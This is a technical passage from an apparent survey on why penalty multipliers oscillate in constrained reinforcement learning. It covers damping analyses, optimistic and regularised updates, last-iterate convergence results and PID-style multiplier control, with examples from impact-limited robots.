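If the policy moves first and the multiplier then uses the new x, the second line becomes v ← v + η(new u). In the linear example this keeps the quantity

u² + v² − ηuv

exactly constant. The path is now a slightly stretched circle, and at η = 0.1 the distance from the solution varies by about 5% on the way round. The swings never grow, but they never shrink either. Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018), in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks*, prove both halves of this contrast. Zhang and colleagues add that alternating updates preserve energy, much as a frictionless pendulum does.

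In the training loop that Stooke and colleagues use, the multiplier responds to the latest cost and the policy then trains with the new multiplier, so their updates alternate. But alternating updates differ from simultaneous ones only by one update of delay. If the multiplier uses a cost estimate that is one update old, the scheme becomes simultaneous again, and the 37% growth per turn returns. With an estimate two updates old, the growth rises to about 86% per turn.

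### Curvature acts as friction

The curved gain, 2x − x²/2, has a slope of 2 − x, so the policy moves in proportion to 2 − x − λ, which equals −u − v. Let r be the multiplier's step size divided by the policy's. For very small steps, with time measured so that the policy's rate is 1,

u̇ = −u − v and v̇ = ru,

where a dot means a rate of change. Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

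ü + u̇ + ru = 0.

A weight on a spring obeys the same equation. The term ru is the spring's pull towards the budget and u̇ is friction. Trying solutions of the form e^(st) leads to s² + s + r = 0, so

s = (−1 ± √(1 − 4r))/2.

For r up to 1/4, both values of s are real and negative, and x approaches the budget without oscillating. Above 1/4, the square root is imaginary, and x oscillates with shrinking amplitude. The linear gain has no damping term, so its oscillations never die out at any r.

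Baelde (2026), in *Parametric Resonance in Primal-Dual Learning for Slowly Non-Stationary Constrained MDPs*, derives the general condition for a problem with one constraint. Oscillation starts when r exceeds (a/c)²/4, where a is the curvature of the reward and c is how strongly the cost responds to the policy. Both equal 1 in the example. Halving the curvature cuts the largest r that avoids oscillation to a quarter, so when the trade-off between influence and impact is nearly linear, oscillation starts at a small r.

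The table shows what happens with the curved gain if x reaches the budget (x = 1) before any penalty has built up (λ = 0). The policy's step size is 0.001.

| r | Highest x | Highest λ | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.96 | 1.0 | No oscillation, but the excess takes about 69,000 updates to halve |
| 1 | 1.55 | 1.2 | x dips to 0.91 and then settles |
| 100 | 1.09 | 1.9 | A swing every 630 updates, each about three-quarters the size of the last |

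Finite step sizes reduce the damping. In this example, simultaneous updates fail to converge once the multiplier's step size reaches 1, whatever the policy's step size is. Alternating the updates raises that limit to 38 when the policy's step size is 0.1. Zhang and colleagues prove that both schemes converge near a solution when only one side has curvature, provided the two sides are fully coupled. The multiplier's side never has curvature, because the Lagrangian is always linear in λ.

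### Platt and Barr's equation

The spring equation has a version for any number of parameters. Platt and Barr, in *Constrained Differential Optimization* (1988), derived it for early neural networks, and Stooke and colleagues brought it to reinforcement learning. With θ for the policy's parameters and J_C = d as the constraint, it reads

θ̈ + Aθ̇ + r(J_C − d)g_C = 0,

A = −∇²J_R + λ∇²J_C.

The matrices ∇²J_R and ∇²J_C contain the second derivatives of the reward and the cost, which measure their curvature in each direction. The damping matrix A takes the place of the friction coefficient.

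Platt and Barr's proof uses an energy, as in physics:

E = ½|θ̇|² + (r/2)(J_C − d)².

The first term of E is the energy of motion, and the second is the energy stored in the spring. Differentiating E and substituting the equation above shows that E changes at a rate of −θ̇ᵀAθ̇. If A is positive definite, meaning there is friction in every direction, E falls whenever the parameters move. If the parameters also stay bounded, training comes to rest at a point that satisfies the constraint. Both conditions always hold for a quadratic objective that curves the right way and a linear constraint.

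Platt and Barr also tried a problem with a linear objective, in which the task was to recover a grid of zeros and ones from a noisy signal. The swings did not die out until the researchers added an extra penalty.

With a neural-network policy, A is not guaranteed to be positive definite, and it changes during training. The gain x² is an example of what can go wrong: it gets steeper as x grows, so the friction is negative and the swings grow even with infinitely small steps.

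The second term of A also implies that the shape of the impact measure affects stability, although this inference comes from the formula rather than from an experiment. A measure that penalizes each further disturbance more than the last adds damping, and adds more as λ rises. A measure that levels off, such as one that barely penalizes any broken vase after the first, removes damping and probably makes a learned multiplier less stable.

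### The quarter-cycle lag

Because λ is a running total of J_C − d, it peaks when the cost falls back to the budget. In a regular cycle, that is a quarter of a cycle, or 90 degrees, after the cost peaks. Stooke and colleagues point out this lag in their training curves. In control engineering, a rule that responds only to accumulated error is called integral control, and a 90-degree lag is typical when such a rule is badly tuned.

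λ would trail the cost by a quarter of a cycle even if something else caused the oscillation, because λ adds up the cost over time, so the lag doesn't identify the cause. A better test is to freeze λ near its average value for a while. If the cost keeps swinging, λ is not the cause.

Stooke and colleagues saw overshoot or oscillation in most of the Safety Gym tasks they tried, in which simulated robots must reach goals or press buttons while avoiding hazards. As they raised the multiplier's step size over a wide range in one task, the swings in cost became smaller and faster and eventually disappeared.

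Baelde calls this an unresolved puzzle, because in theory a faster multiplier leaves less friction relative to the spring. Baelde tentatively suggests that the learning policy disturbs the loop only at certain frequencies, and that a fast enough multiplier responds at higher ones. The table for the curved gain suggests a simpler partial explanation. As r rises from 1 to 100, the overshoot in x shrinks from 0.55 to 0.09, while the overshoot in λ grows from 0.2 to 0.9. The instability moves from the cost into the multiplier, where an engineer who plots only the cost would miss it. This fits the results at Stooke and colleagues' fastest setting, where the cost held steady while the multiplier jumped between extremes and the robot earned less reward.

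### Slow multipliers

Convergence proofs usually avoid the oscillation by making the multiplier λ change much more slowly than the policy. *A Distributed Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization* (2024) explains why this works. If λ's step size shrinks faster than the policy's, so that their ratio goes to zero, λ is practically constant while the policy trains, and training the policy is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. Each update to λ is then based on a policy that has finished adapting. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) uses three speeds, with the critic fastest, the policy next and the multiplier slowest.

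λ grows only when cost exceeds the budget. Counting from the last time λ was 0, the total excess over all updates, minus any shortfall, equals λ/η. If the right value is λ = 1, reaching it with η = 0.1 takes a total excess of 10, or ten updates with a cost of 2 against a budget of 1. With η = 0.00001, as in the slowest row of the table, it takes 100,000. Stooke and colleagues also object that a slow multiplier may allow many policies that break the limit before the penalty takes full effect. If the robot learns in a simulator, this wastes only time, but in a real workshop the excess consists of broken objects.

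The argument also depends on an assumption that *A Distributed Primal-Dual Method* makes, that the policy settles at a single point for each λ and that this point moves continuously as λ changes. The curved gain satisfies this assumption, with x = 2 − λ. The linear gain violates it, because the best x jumps from 2 to 0 as λ passes 1. Updating λ more slowly then keeps it closer to 1, but x still swings across its whole range.

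In practice, implementations have done the opposite of what the proofs assume. Baelde found that the default multiplier step sizes in three widely used safe reinforcement learning libraries were 117 to 167 times the policy's. These ratios are upper bounds, but they are far from the conditions in the proofs. *LOCU* (2026), which covers several constraints at once, reports that the multiplier's feedback loop can dominate training and make the result sensitive to the starting λ and the relative step sizes. An agent with both an impact budget and an ordinary safety limit would have two such loops acting on one policy.

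### Instant multipliers

At the opposite extreme, the multiplier adjusts fully and immediately. For a fixed policy, it is 0 if the policy is under budget and at its maximum if the policy is over budget, as with an exact penalty. Yu and colleagues point out that this happens even when the cost estimate is perfect. A bonus for random actions doesn't change this, because the bonus is constant while the policy is fixed.

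If the policy also responded fully, neither would ever settle. Take the curved gain, with λ limited to between 0 and 2:

1. At λ = 0 the best x is 2.
2. At x = 2 the agent is over budget, so λ jumps to 2.
3. At λ = 2 the best x is 0.
4. At x = 0 the agent is under budget, so λ returns to 0.

The curvature that made gradual updates settle does not help here. Adding λ²/(2β) to the objective minimised over λ makes λ respond gradually, so that above the budget λ = β(J_C − d), up to the maximum. Yu and colleagues note that λ still stays at 0 until the policy has exceeded its budget, and that λ can lag behind the policy if the cost estimates arrive late.

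### Noise and stale estimates

Real training keeps disturbing the loop, so it doesn't come to rest even when it is damped. The algorithm estimates J_C from a limited number of runs, and λ accumulates the errors along with the signal. In the curved example with r = 100, suppose each cost estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, a tenth of the budget. In the long run, the standard deviation is about 0.02 for x and about 0.2 for λ. Because the loop responds most strongly near its own frequency, even purely random errors produce fairly regular oscillations with a period of about 630 updates.

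Averaging the cost over more runs reduces the error in the estimate but makes it less current. Baelde tested a small actor-critic agent whose multiplier used either the latest step's cost or the average over the last ten steps. Averaging cut the loop's damping ratio, a measure of friction relative to the spring, from 0.063 to 0.034.

The policy and the multiplier also often use different cost estimates. The policy update requires an estimate of how actions affect cost, so it uses a critic trained on older data, while the multiplier update requires only the total cost and uses the latest measurements. Baelde shows that a regular change in the environment can amplify the loop's oscillations through this mismatch. If the cost of an action rises and falls at twice the loop's own frequency, and only the multiplier's estimate reflects this, each change adds a little energy to the oscillation, as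 a child on a swing does by standing and squatting twice per cycle. Above a threshold mismatch, the oscillations grow until the bound λ ≥ 0 limits them. With the curved gain, this threshold is about 18% at r = 100, and below r ≈ 1 no realistic mismatch reaches it.

Baelde's test agent chose one number between 0 and 1, and its cost per unit of action rose and fell by 40%. With r near 100, the multiplier swung widely and regularly in all ten runs at the most dangerous frequency, but with r near 10 it did so in none. Giving the critic the timing of the environment's changes as an input prevented the swings in all 75 runs that used it. The swings reduced the agent's reward from 0.248 to 0.227, but a check on average cost would not have detected them because the average stayed within the limit throughout.

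A learned impact penalty may suffer less from this mismatch, because there is often no direct measurement of impact, so the policy and multiplier updates must both use the same learned estimate. But the multiplier then keeps only the estimate at the budget, and engineers lack the measured cost that they could use to correct the estimate in Baelde's problem.

### A reward that moves

Baelde lets the cost change over time but keeps the reward fixed, so the following account of influence-seeking agents is an inference. As the discriminator learns to recognise the agent's skills, the influence reward gets stronger, and the right λ rises with it. If the gain in the example doubles, the right λ goes from 1 to 2. The multiplier can make that change only by accumulating another 1/η of excess impact. An agent that has already learned to stay within its budget would therefore exceed it again because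 the discriminator improved. A slow multiplier makes the excess worse and may never catch up while the discriminator is still improving.

The discriminator could also add to the swings directly. When λ is high, the skills shrink to a few harmless states where they look alike. The discriminator then becomes less accurate, which weakens the influence reward and further reduces the incentive to spread out. When λ falls and the skills do spread, the reward stays weak until the discriminator learns to tell them apart, so it may strengthen just when λ is near its lowest. In the spring analogy, a reward that grows with influence after a delay reduces friction. The size of the effect would depend on how quickly the discriminator learns compared with the length of a swing. An experimenter could measure it by freezing the discriminator partway through a run and checking whether the swings in impact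 get smaller.

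## Whether the final policy converges

Primal-dual training produces thousands of policies, and most convergence theorems are about their average, but engineers deploy a single policy, usually the last one. Making the last policy converge requires changing the updates, and the two best-studied changes are optimistic gradients and regularisation. The theorems and experiments in this section concern ordinary costs or abstract min-max problems, not impact penalties. However, the two simplest test problems have the same structure as an influence reward and an impact penalty that measure the same quantity.

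### Why the average converges

The averaging argument behind Overman and Bayati's guarantee also applies to primal-dual training. As long as λ stays bounded, the average cost after T updates exceeds d by at most an amount proportional to 1/T, however widely the cost swings. In the turn of the spiral traced above, λ started and ended at 1.00, so the excesses and shortfalls cancelled and x averaged almost exactly 1, although it ranged from about 0.4 to 1.7.

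A similar argument covers the reward. The policies produced by gradient updates earn nearly as much, on average, as the best single policy would have earned against the same sequence of λs. Together, the arguments show that the average policy and average multiplier approach a solution, which researchers call average-iterate convergence. Daskalakis and colleagues cite the standard result that, with a step size proportional to 1/√T, the error of the average is at most proportional to 1/√T. Last-iterate convergence means that the current policy and multiplier themselves approach a solution.

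### Deploying a mixture

The average here is over occupation measures, not network weights. To get the average behaviour, the engineer stores every policy from training, picks one at random at the start of each run, and uses it until the run ends. Lu and colleagues point out that this takes a lot of memory and that the constraint holds only on average over the random choice.

Suppose training has alternated between two policies for the workshop robot, a careful one that disturbs one object per run and a fast one that disturbs three. If the robot picks between them with equal probability before each run, it disturbs two objects on average, which meets its budget. If the engineer instead picks one at random and installs it permanently, there is a 50% chance that the robot will disturb three objects in every run.

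In a small finite problem, a single policy can reproduce the mixture of stored policies by choosing each action in a state as often as the stored policies together chose it there. This requires knowing how often each policy visits each state, which is impractical for a large network. Averaging the networks' weights is easy but is not guaranteed to reproduce the mixture, because a network's behaviour is not a linear function of its weights. *ReLOAD* (Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2023) tested both kinds of averaging on a problem with two states. The average converged when the agent stored its policy as a table, but averaging network weights did not work.

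Another option is to save many policies and keep one whose measured cost is within the budget d. This can work when the cost passes smoothly through d on each swing. It fails in problems like the patrol between two rooms, where training jumps between policies that each neglect one room. Picking the best of many noisy measurements also favours policies that measured well by chance, so the engineer would need to retest the chosen policy on fresh runs.

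### A test with two actions

Lu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a two-armed bandit, in which the agent repeatedly chooses between two actions and nothing carries over from one choice to the next. The first action earns 1 and the second earns 0, but the agent must choose the second at least 70% of the time. Equivalently, the first action has a cost of 1 and the budget is 0.3. If p is the probability of the first action, the Lagrangian is

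p − λ(p − 0.3).

Reward and cost both equal p, so this is the linear gain case again with a different budget. The solution is p = 0.3 and λ = 1.

Lu and colleagues ran NPG-PD, a standard primal-dual method, for 1,000 steps, and it kept oscillating. The method changes the log-odds of the first action in proportion to 1 − λ and changes λ in proportion to p − 0.3. Neither change depends on the variable being updated, so nothing damps the oscillation. Using probabilities instead of an unrestricted x does not add damping.

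### Optimistic updates

An optimistic update adds the latest change in the gradient, as a guess at where the gradient is heading. If g_k is the gradient at step k, the update is

η(g_k + (g_k − g_{k−1})) = η(2g_k − g_{k−1}).

In the linear example, where u = x − 1 and v = λ − 1, this becomes

u ← u − η(2v − previous v)

v ← v + η(2u − previous u).

As the point moves around the solution, the gradient turns with it, and the difference between successive gradients points inwards. At η = 0.1, the plain part of the step increases the distance from the solution by about 0.5%, while the correction reduces it by about 1%, so each step multiplies the distance by about 0.995. If x starts at 1.5, it returns to about 1.37 after one turn, compared with 1.68 without the correction.

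The method converges slowly when the step size η is small, because the inward pull is proportional to η². Halving the distance takes about 137 steps at η = 0.1 and nearly 14,000 at η = 0.01. The method diverges when η is above about 0.58.

Daskalakis and colleagues proved that the last iterate of this method converges on bilinear problems. A related method, extragradient, takes a trial step, computes the gradient there, and then applies that gradient from the original point. It shrinks the distance at almost the same rate in the linear example but needs two gradients per step.

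Chavdarova and colleagues also analyse lookahead, which runs several plain steps and then moves part of the way back to its starting point. In the linear example, 31 plain steps at η = 0.1 cover about half a turn. Moving halfway back then gives x = 0.96 and λ = 1.02, very close to the solution. Lookahead gets some of the benefit of averaging, but choosing the number of steps this well requires knowing the length of a cycle.

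Moskovitz and colleagues prove that making only the multiplier optimistic, which would conveniently leave the policy's algorithm unchanged, does not always produce convergence. In the linear example, the swings then grow by about 0.3% per turn, slowly enough to look like a steady cycle. But the result applies only to this exact correction. Doubling the correction on the multiplier alone would make the same example converge, so the proof does not rule out other methods that change only the multiplier.

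### ReLOAD

ReLOAD applies optimistic updates to deep reinforcement learning. The main difficulty is that training estimates each gradient from a different batch of experience, so subtracting the last gradient from the current one may give mostly noise. To avoid this, ReLOAD keeps a copy of the previous value network and evaluates both networks on the same batch. The policy then trains on twice the new value minus the old one, and the multiplier uses the corresponding combination of costs. ReLOAD also keeps each policy update within a trust region.

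Moskovitz and colleagues first tested this on a two-state problem in which the reward and the constrained quantity were identical and the agent was allowed at most half of the maximum reward. ReLOAD converged to the solution, apart from some noise when they used a neural network. ReLOAD without optimism circled the solution, and ReLOAD without its trust region also failed to converge.

In the game Catch, the agent moves a paddle to catch falling balls but may spend only a limited time on the left side of the screen. With plain updates, the agent alternated between catching the balls but staying too long on the left, and ignoring balls that fell there. The agent trained with ReLOAD waited on the right until the last moment, then crossed over to make the catch.

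The ReLOAD researchers also trained a simulated walking robot with a limit on its height. Plain updates usually left it either walking upright, which broke the limit, or lying on the ground. ReLOAD produced a kneeling walk. Averaging the plain method's learning curves over several random seeds made training look stable, because the runs oscillated out of step with each other. A plot of one run showed the oscillation clearly.

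ReLOAD had the highest average score in all five simulated control tasks in its main comparison, ahead of plain updates and a fixed λ taken from earlier runs. The score deducts reward in proportion to any excess cost, so a policy can score highly and still exceed its limit. The tasks were chosen because standard agents oscillate on them, so the results do not show how common oscillation is. The ReLOAD paper also reports that an existing benchmark used limits so extreme that oscillation was not a threat.

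Moskovitz and colleagues prove convergence for exact updates to the occupation measure, but they acknowledge that they have no theory for the non-convex version that trains a network. Their experiments show smaller oscillations in that setting, which is a useful but weaker result than convergence.

*Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proves a stronger result for an optimistic method that updates the policy directly. In finite problems with exact gradients, the distance to a solution shrinks by at least a fixed percentage per step. The proof requires that every state be a possible starting state and that all optimal policies have the same visit frequency for each state.

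The guaranteed percentage can be tiny, though. For a problem with ten equally likely starting states, two actions, a discount factor of 0.9, and a policy that satisfies the constraint with a margin of 1, the formula guarantees only that the squared distance will halve about every 10²² steps. This assumes a value of 1 for the constant that the theorem leaves unspecified. The method evidently converges much faster in practice, since Ding and colleagues ran it to convergence on their own test problem.

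### Adding curvature

Regularisation changes the problem so that plain updates have some friction. The usual choice is an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for acting randomly, together with a small quadratic term in λ. In the linear example x is not a probability, so a quadratic term can stand in for the entropy:

x − λ(x − 1) − (τ/2)x² + (τ/2)λ².

The policy still maximises this expression and the multiplier still minimises it, and each update now includes a pull of strength τ towards zero. At τ = 0.1 and η = 0.1, the distance to the solution shrinks by a factor of 0.995 per step, the same as with optimistic updates. But the solution has moved to x = 1.09 and λ = 0.89, so the final policy exceeds its budget by 9%.

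Reducing τ to 0.01 cuts the excess to about 1%, a tenth of its earlier value, but plain updates then converge only if η is below 0.02. At η = 0.01, the distance takes nearly 14,000 steps to halve, compared with about 140 before.

Ding and colleagues prove a bound with the same trade-off for their regularised method, RPG-PD. The squared distance to the regularised solution shrinks by a factor of about e^(−ητ) per step until it is of order η/τ. To get within ε of both the best reward and the limit, they set τ in proportion to ε² and η in proportion to ε⁴. The remaining squared distance is then of order ε², and the number of steps is about 1/(ητ), or 1/ε⁶.

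The engineer can also remove the violation by training with a slightly tighter budget. In the example with τ = 0.1, a training budget of 0.91 puts x at 1.00. Ding and colleagues prove that a suitable margin exists for both of their methods when ε is small enough. Finding the right margin would take some trial and error, because the bias depends on the final λ.

In the main experiment, RPG-PD oscillated at first and then settled slightly below the maximum reward. The optimistic method reached the maximum with almost no oscillation, while NPG-PD kept oscillating and ended up violating the constraint. The method with a controller-style multiplier was stable but earned much less reward. All four methods used a step size of 0.1, so tuning each one might have changed the comparison.

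### Dual descent

Dual descent makes the optimization over λ well defined by holding λ fixed, training the policy until it is nearly optimal for that λ, measuring the cost, and only then updating λ. It needs the entropy bonus to break ties between policies and make the best policy change smoothly as λ changes.

In the bandit, the best policy at a given λ is

p = 1/(1 + e^((λ − 1)/τ)).

At τ = 0.01, p falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 over a narrow range around λ = 1 and equals 0.3 at λ = 1.0085. This λ determines the policy once training has found it. But a small τ makes p sensitive to errors in λ. Here, p rises to 0.54 if λ is 0.01 too low and falls to 0.14 if it is 0.01 too high.

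Lu and colleagues start from dual descent and reduce the amount of policy training between updates to λ. Their algorithm repeats the following steps:

1. Take K policy steps at the current λ, starting from the previous policy.
2. Measure the cost and update λ, with a small pull towards zero from the quadratic term.

After the last update, it freezes λ and trains the policy for J more steps. The engineer deploys the policy from this final phase.

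This is dual descent when K is large, and ordinary primal-dual training with regularisation and a final phase at fixed λ when K = 1. One policy step can be enough because λ, and therefore the best policy, changes only slightly between updates. A policy that is already close to the best one can then stay close.

If the first policy is accurate enough, each policy step roughly squares the gap between the current policy and the best one, then multiplies it by γ/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9 this factor is 9, so a gap of 0.01 shrinks to 0.0009, while a gap of 0.1 shrinks only to 0.09. At γ = 0.99 the factor is 99, so the gap shrinks only if it is already below about 0.01.

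On the bandit, their method with K = 1 converged without the oscillation seen in NPG-PD. This is an easy case for the theory because its update finds the exact best policy for a bandit in one step, so the result does not test whether a policy can keep up with λ. Their settings put the regularised solution at p = 0.31 instead of 0.30. Since λ starts at 0 and rises by at most 0.007 per update, the agent chooses the costly action almost every time for roughly the first 140 updates.

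Lu and colleagues also compared the K = 1 method with five others, including ReLOAD and RPG-PD, in two gridworlds with 21 and 25 states. The K = 1 method converged fastest and did not oscillate. They tuned each method and kept the settings that gave the highest final reward while meeting the limit to within 0.001.

### What the rates mean

Theorists usually report how the number of policy-gradient evaluations grows as the permitted error ε shrinks. A rate of Õ(1/ε⁵) means the number grows no faster than 1/ε⁵, ignoring constant factors and logarithms. The table shows the growth from the power of ε alone.

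| Method | Rate | At ε = 0.1 | At ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues, policy nearly optimal at each λ | 1/ε² | 100 | 10,000 |
| Lu and colleagues, K = 1 with an accurate first policy | 1/ε^3.5 | 3,200 | 10 million |
| Lu and colleagues, K = 1 from any first policy | 1/ε⁵ | 100,000 | 10 billion |
| Ding and colleagues, RPG-PD | 1/ε⁶ | 1 million | 1 trillion |

If rewards are at most 1 per step and γ = 0.9, the return is at most 10, so an error of ε = 0.1 is 1% of the range. With an accurate first policy, the general rate is 1/ε^(2 + 3/2^K), which at ε = 0.1 is about 3,200 for K = 1, 560 for K = 2 and 240 for K = 3. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the first few extra policy steps.

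The omitted constants can be enormous, so these results don't predict how long training will take. For a single constraint, Lu and colleagues' first theorem sets the multiplier's step size to τ(1 − γ)³, which is 10⁻⁷ at τ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99. The discounted cost can exceed its limit by at most 100, so the multiplier λ rises by at most 0.00001 per update and needs at least 100,000 updates to reach 1.

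In the gridworld with γ = 0.9, the analysis allows a step size of at most about 2 × 10⁻⁷, but the smallest one used in the experiments was 0.0001, 500 times larger. The method still converged. The proof therefore supports the general design better than it supports any particular setting.

The rates also depend on different assumptions. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes the goal of this research as last-iterate guarantees for several constraints, with rates that do not depend on the number of states or actions. RPG-PD's rate is nearly independent of both, but its analysis covers only one constraint. Lu and colleagues allow several constraints. They also do not need the assumption, made in most earlier proofs, that every state is a possible starting state. A robot that always starts from the same charging dock would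 violate that assumption.

### Deep networks and moving rewards

None of these theorems covers a deep network trained on sampled data. Lu and colleagues extend theirs to policies built from a fixed set of features, but the features must represent the value of every action to within about ε⁴, which is 0.0001 at ε = 0.1, ignoring constants. They leave large control tasks and general networks to future work. *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) states that no earlier last-iterate algorithm had both guarantees in simplified settings and an efficient implementation for large problems.

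Better proofs may not be enough to close the gap. Chavdarova and colleagues cite a result that, in a large class of non-convex problems, all the popular min-max methods almost always end up in a cycle that contains no solution. They also note that noise can stop a convergent method from converging, even when the step size shrinks over time.

An influence reward adds another problem because the objective changes during training. Feng, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Last-iterate Convergence in Time-varying Zero-sum Games*, studied bilinear problems in which the payoffs change on a repeating schedule while the solution stays the same. They proved that extragradient converges and gave an example where optimistic updates diverge at any step size. The payoffs in that example reverse sign every round, so the optimistic step 2g_k − g_{k−1} is roughly 3g_k, which triples the plain step instead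 of correcting it inwards. Extragradient avoids this because it computes both gradients within the same round. *Last-iterate Convergence Separation between Extra-gradient and Optimism in Constrained Periodic Games* (2024) extends the contrast to problems where the variables have limits.

A discriminator is unlikely to reverse the influence reward at every update, but optimistic updates also diverged in a test where the payoffs changed without reversing. Feng and colleagues proved that optimistic updates do converge if the changes in payoffs die out faster than 1/t, where t is the number of rounds. Extragradient converges as long as the changes eventually die out. Neither result fully covers an influence-seeking agent, because the correct λ also changes as its discriminator improves.

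The final phase in Lu and colleagues' algorithm suggests a precaution that does not depend on their rates. An engineer could stop updating the discriminator, the penalty network and λ near the end of training, keep a small entropy bonus, and continue training only the policy. The policy would then face an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with a fixed reward, so λ and the discriminator could no longer cause swings. This would not correct a badly chosen λ, and the bandit shows how much an error of 0.01 can matter when the entropy bonus is small. The engineer would still have to measure the final policy's impact in fresh runs, and resume updating λ if that impact was over budget.

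## Ways to damp the penalty weight

Another way to stabilise training is to change how λ reacts to the cost, leaving the policy's algorithm almost unchanged. The idea comes from control engineering, where a controller measures a quantity, compares it with a target and adjusts an input to close the gap, as a thermostat does with a heater. Here the quantity is the cost J_C, the target is the budget d, and the input is λ. Every experiment below used ordinary safety costs, so any lesson for impact penalties is an inference.

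### Proportional and derivative terms

The ordinary multiplier is an integral controller, because λ is proportional to the accumulated excess cost. Stooke and colleagues added the other two terms of a standard PID controller: a proportional term, which responds to the current excess, and a derivative term, which responds to a recent rise. The engineer chooses three gains, K_P, K_I and K_D, and sets a running total I to 0. After each batch of runs, the algorithm works as follows:

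1. Measure the average cost J_C.
2. Compute the excess, Δ = J_C − d.
3. Compute the rise since the last measurement, ∂ = max(0, J_C − previous J_C).
4. Update the running total, I ← max(0, I + Δ).
5. Set λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂).
6. Store J_C and update the policy with the new λ.

With K_P = K_D = 0, this is the ordinary multiplier with a step size of K_I.

Suppose the workshop robot may disturb two objects per run, and the gains are K_P = 0.5, K_I = 0.1 and K_D = 0.5. The robot disturbed four objects last run and five this run, and I has reached 9. Then λ = 0.5 × 3 + 0.1 × 9 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.9. If the robot disturbs only two objects on the next run, the excess and the rise are both zero, and λ drops to 0.9. An integral controller would set λ to 0.9 both times. The PID penalty is highest when the robot is causing the most disturbance, and it falls as soon as the robot improves.

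The proportional term acts as friction. In the curved example, a proportional gain of β adds β(x − 1) to λ, and the spring equation becomes

ü + (1 + β)u̇ + ru = 0.

The proportional term raises the friction from 1 to 1 + β, and x stops oscillating once (1 + β)² is at least 4r. This requires β ≥ 1 at r = 1 and β ≥ 19 at r = 100. With the linear gain, the friction rises from 0 to β, so when influence and impact are the same quantity, the proportional term supplies all the damping.

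The table shows the curved example when x reaches the budget before any penalty has built up.

| r | β | Highest x | Highest λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.55 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.37 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 0 | 1.09 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 19 | 1.04 | 1.1 |

With proportional control alone, x would settle at 1 + 1/(1 + β), which is over budget for every finite β. Very large gains cause divergence because the policy takes finite steps. At r = 1 and a policy step size of 0.1, the example diverges once β passes about 19.

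With many parameters, the proportional term adds β g_C g_Cᵀ to Platt and Barr's damping matrix. This added damping is never negative, but it acts only along g_C, so it does not slow movement that leaves C unchanged.

The derivative term behaves more like added mass. It slows the approach to the budget, but by itself it would also make the swings last longer, so Stooke and colleagues let it respond only when the constraint cost is rising. In the curved example at r = 1, a derivative gain of 1 lowers the highest x from 1.55 to 1.45. Stooke and colleagues warn that this term may be prone to instability.

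### The Safety Gym experiments

Stooke and colleagues tested proportional control on four simulated tasks: a point robot reaching goals, a car pressing buttons, and a four-legged robot doing each of these. The cost limits ranged from 25 to 200. For each task they tried K_P = 0, 0.25 and 1 over a wide range of K_I, and summed the cost above the limit over all of training, so a run that broke the limit early and then settled still scored badly.

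Proportional control reduced the total excess in all four tasks when K_I was below 0.1. Above that, the fast integral term dominated. In the four-legged goal task, proportional control reduced most swings to noise level for K_I above 0.0001, and the reward stayed fairly high up to 0.1. An engineer could therefore misjudge K_I by a large factor and still get a usable run.

To find out why a very fast integral controller costs reward, Stooke and colleagues plotted

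u = λ/(1 + λ),

which is the share of the policy update that goes to reducing cost. In the four-legged button task with K_I = 0.1 and no proportional term, u kept jumping close to 1, where the policy learned almost nothing about reward. With K_I = 0.001 and a proportional term, u held fairly steady and the agent could learn about reward at every iteration. The proportional term had damped most of the swings in cost by then too.

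Adding a derivative term removed the remaining overshoot in the same task. In two other tasks, Stooke and colleagues raised the cost limit partway through training, for instance from 10 to 35 for the point robot, and the derivative term made the cost climb to the new limit more gradually. That could suit a designer who raises an impact limit in stages and wants time to inspect the agent at each stage.

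These results are good, but they come from the people who proposed the method, and PID has not always outperformed an ordinary multiplier in independent comparisons.

### Rescaling the policy's step

When λ is large, the policy's gradient g_R − λg_C can be very long, and one step can change the policy too much. All of the Safety Gym runs above, including those with the ordinary multiplier, therefore divided the gradient by 1 + λ:

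(g_R − λg_C)/(1 + λ) = (1 − u)g_R − u g_C.

Dividing the policy update by 1 + λ changes the length of the step but not its direction. At λ = 9, for example, the reward gradient has weight 0.1 and the cost gradient 0.9. As a side effect, the policy moves half as fast near the solution of the curved example, where λ = 1, while the multiplier's speed stays the same, so oscillation starts at r = 1/8 instead of 1/4.

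Chen, Onyejizu and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, derive a similar rule from how quickly the gradient can change. If L_R and L_C bound the rate of change for the reward and cost gradients, then L(λ) = L_R + λL_C bounds it for the gradient of the penalised objective. A larger λ raises this bound, so the policy should take smaller steps. They propose a learning rate proportional to either 1/L(λ) or 1/L(λ)². When L_R = L_C, the 1/L(λ) version scales with λ in the same way as dividing by 1 + λ.

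Their motivating test trained a simulated car with λ fixed. Of the two learning rates tested, 0.0006 worked better at λ = 1 and 0.0003 worked better at λ = 5. Both proposed rules can fit these two points. Their proof assumes that the penalised objective is strongly convex in the policy's parameters, which they acknowledge is not generally true in reinforcement learning. In four benchmark environments, the practical version performed at least as well as constant learning rates and trained more steadily. It can prevent steps that are too long for the current λ, but it does not make λ respond sooner.

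The scale of the rewards also affects the controller. With rewards ten times larger, all its gains have to be ten times higher to produce the same training run. Stooke and colleagues avoid this retuning by multiplying the cost gradient by w = |g_R|/|g_C|, so the policy follows

(1 − u)g_R − u w g_C.

With balancing, λ = 1 always means the two terms have equal strength. The point robot was trained with rewards multiplied by 0.1, 1 and 10, keeping K_I = 0.001 and K_P = 0.1. Without balancing, the three runs behaved very differently, and with the largest rewards λ had not reached its final value when training ended. With balancing, the curves for reward, cost and λ were nearly identical.

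Balancing looks attractive for an influence-seeking agent. Its reward gets stronger as the discriminator improves, and w would rise along with it, so λ would not have to build up more excess impact first. But balancing can also remove useful friction. In the curved example, g_R = 2 − x and g_C = 1, so w = 2 − x and the step becomes

(2 − x)(1 − 2u).

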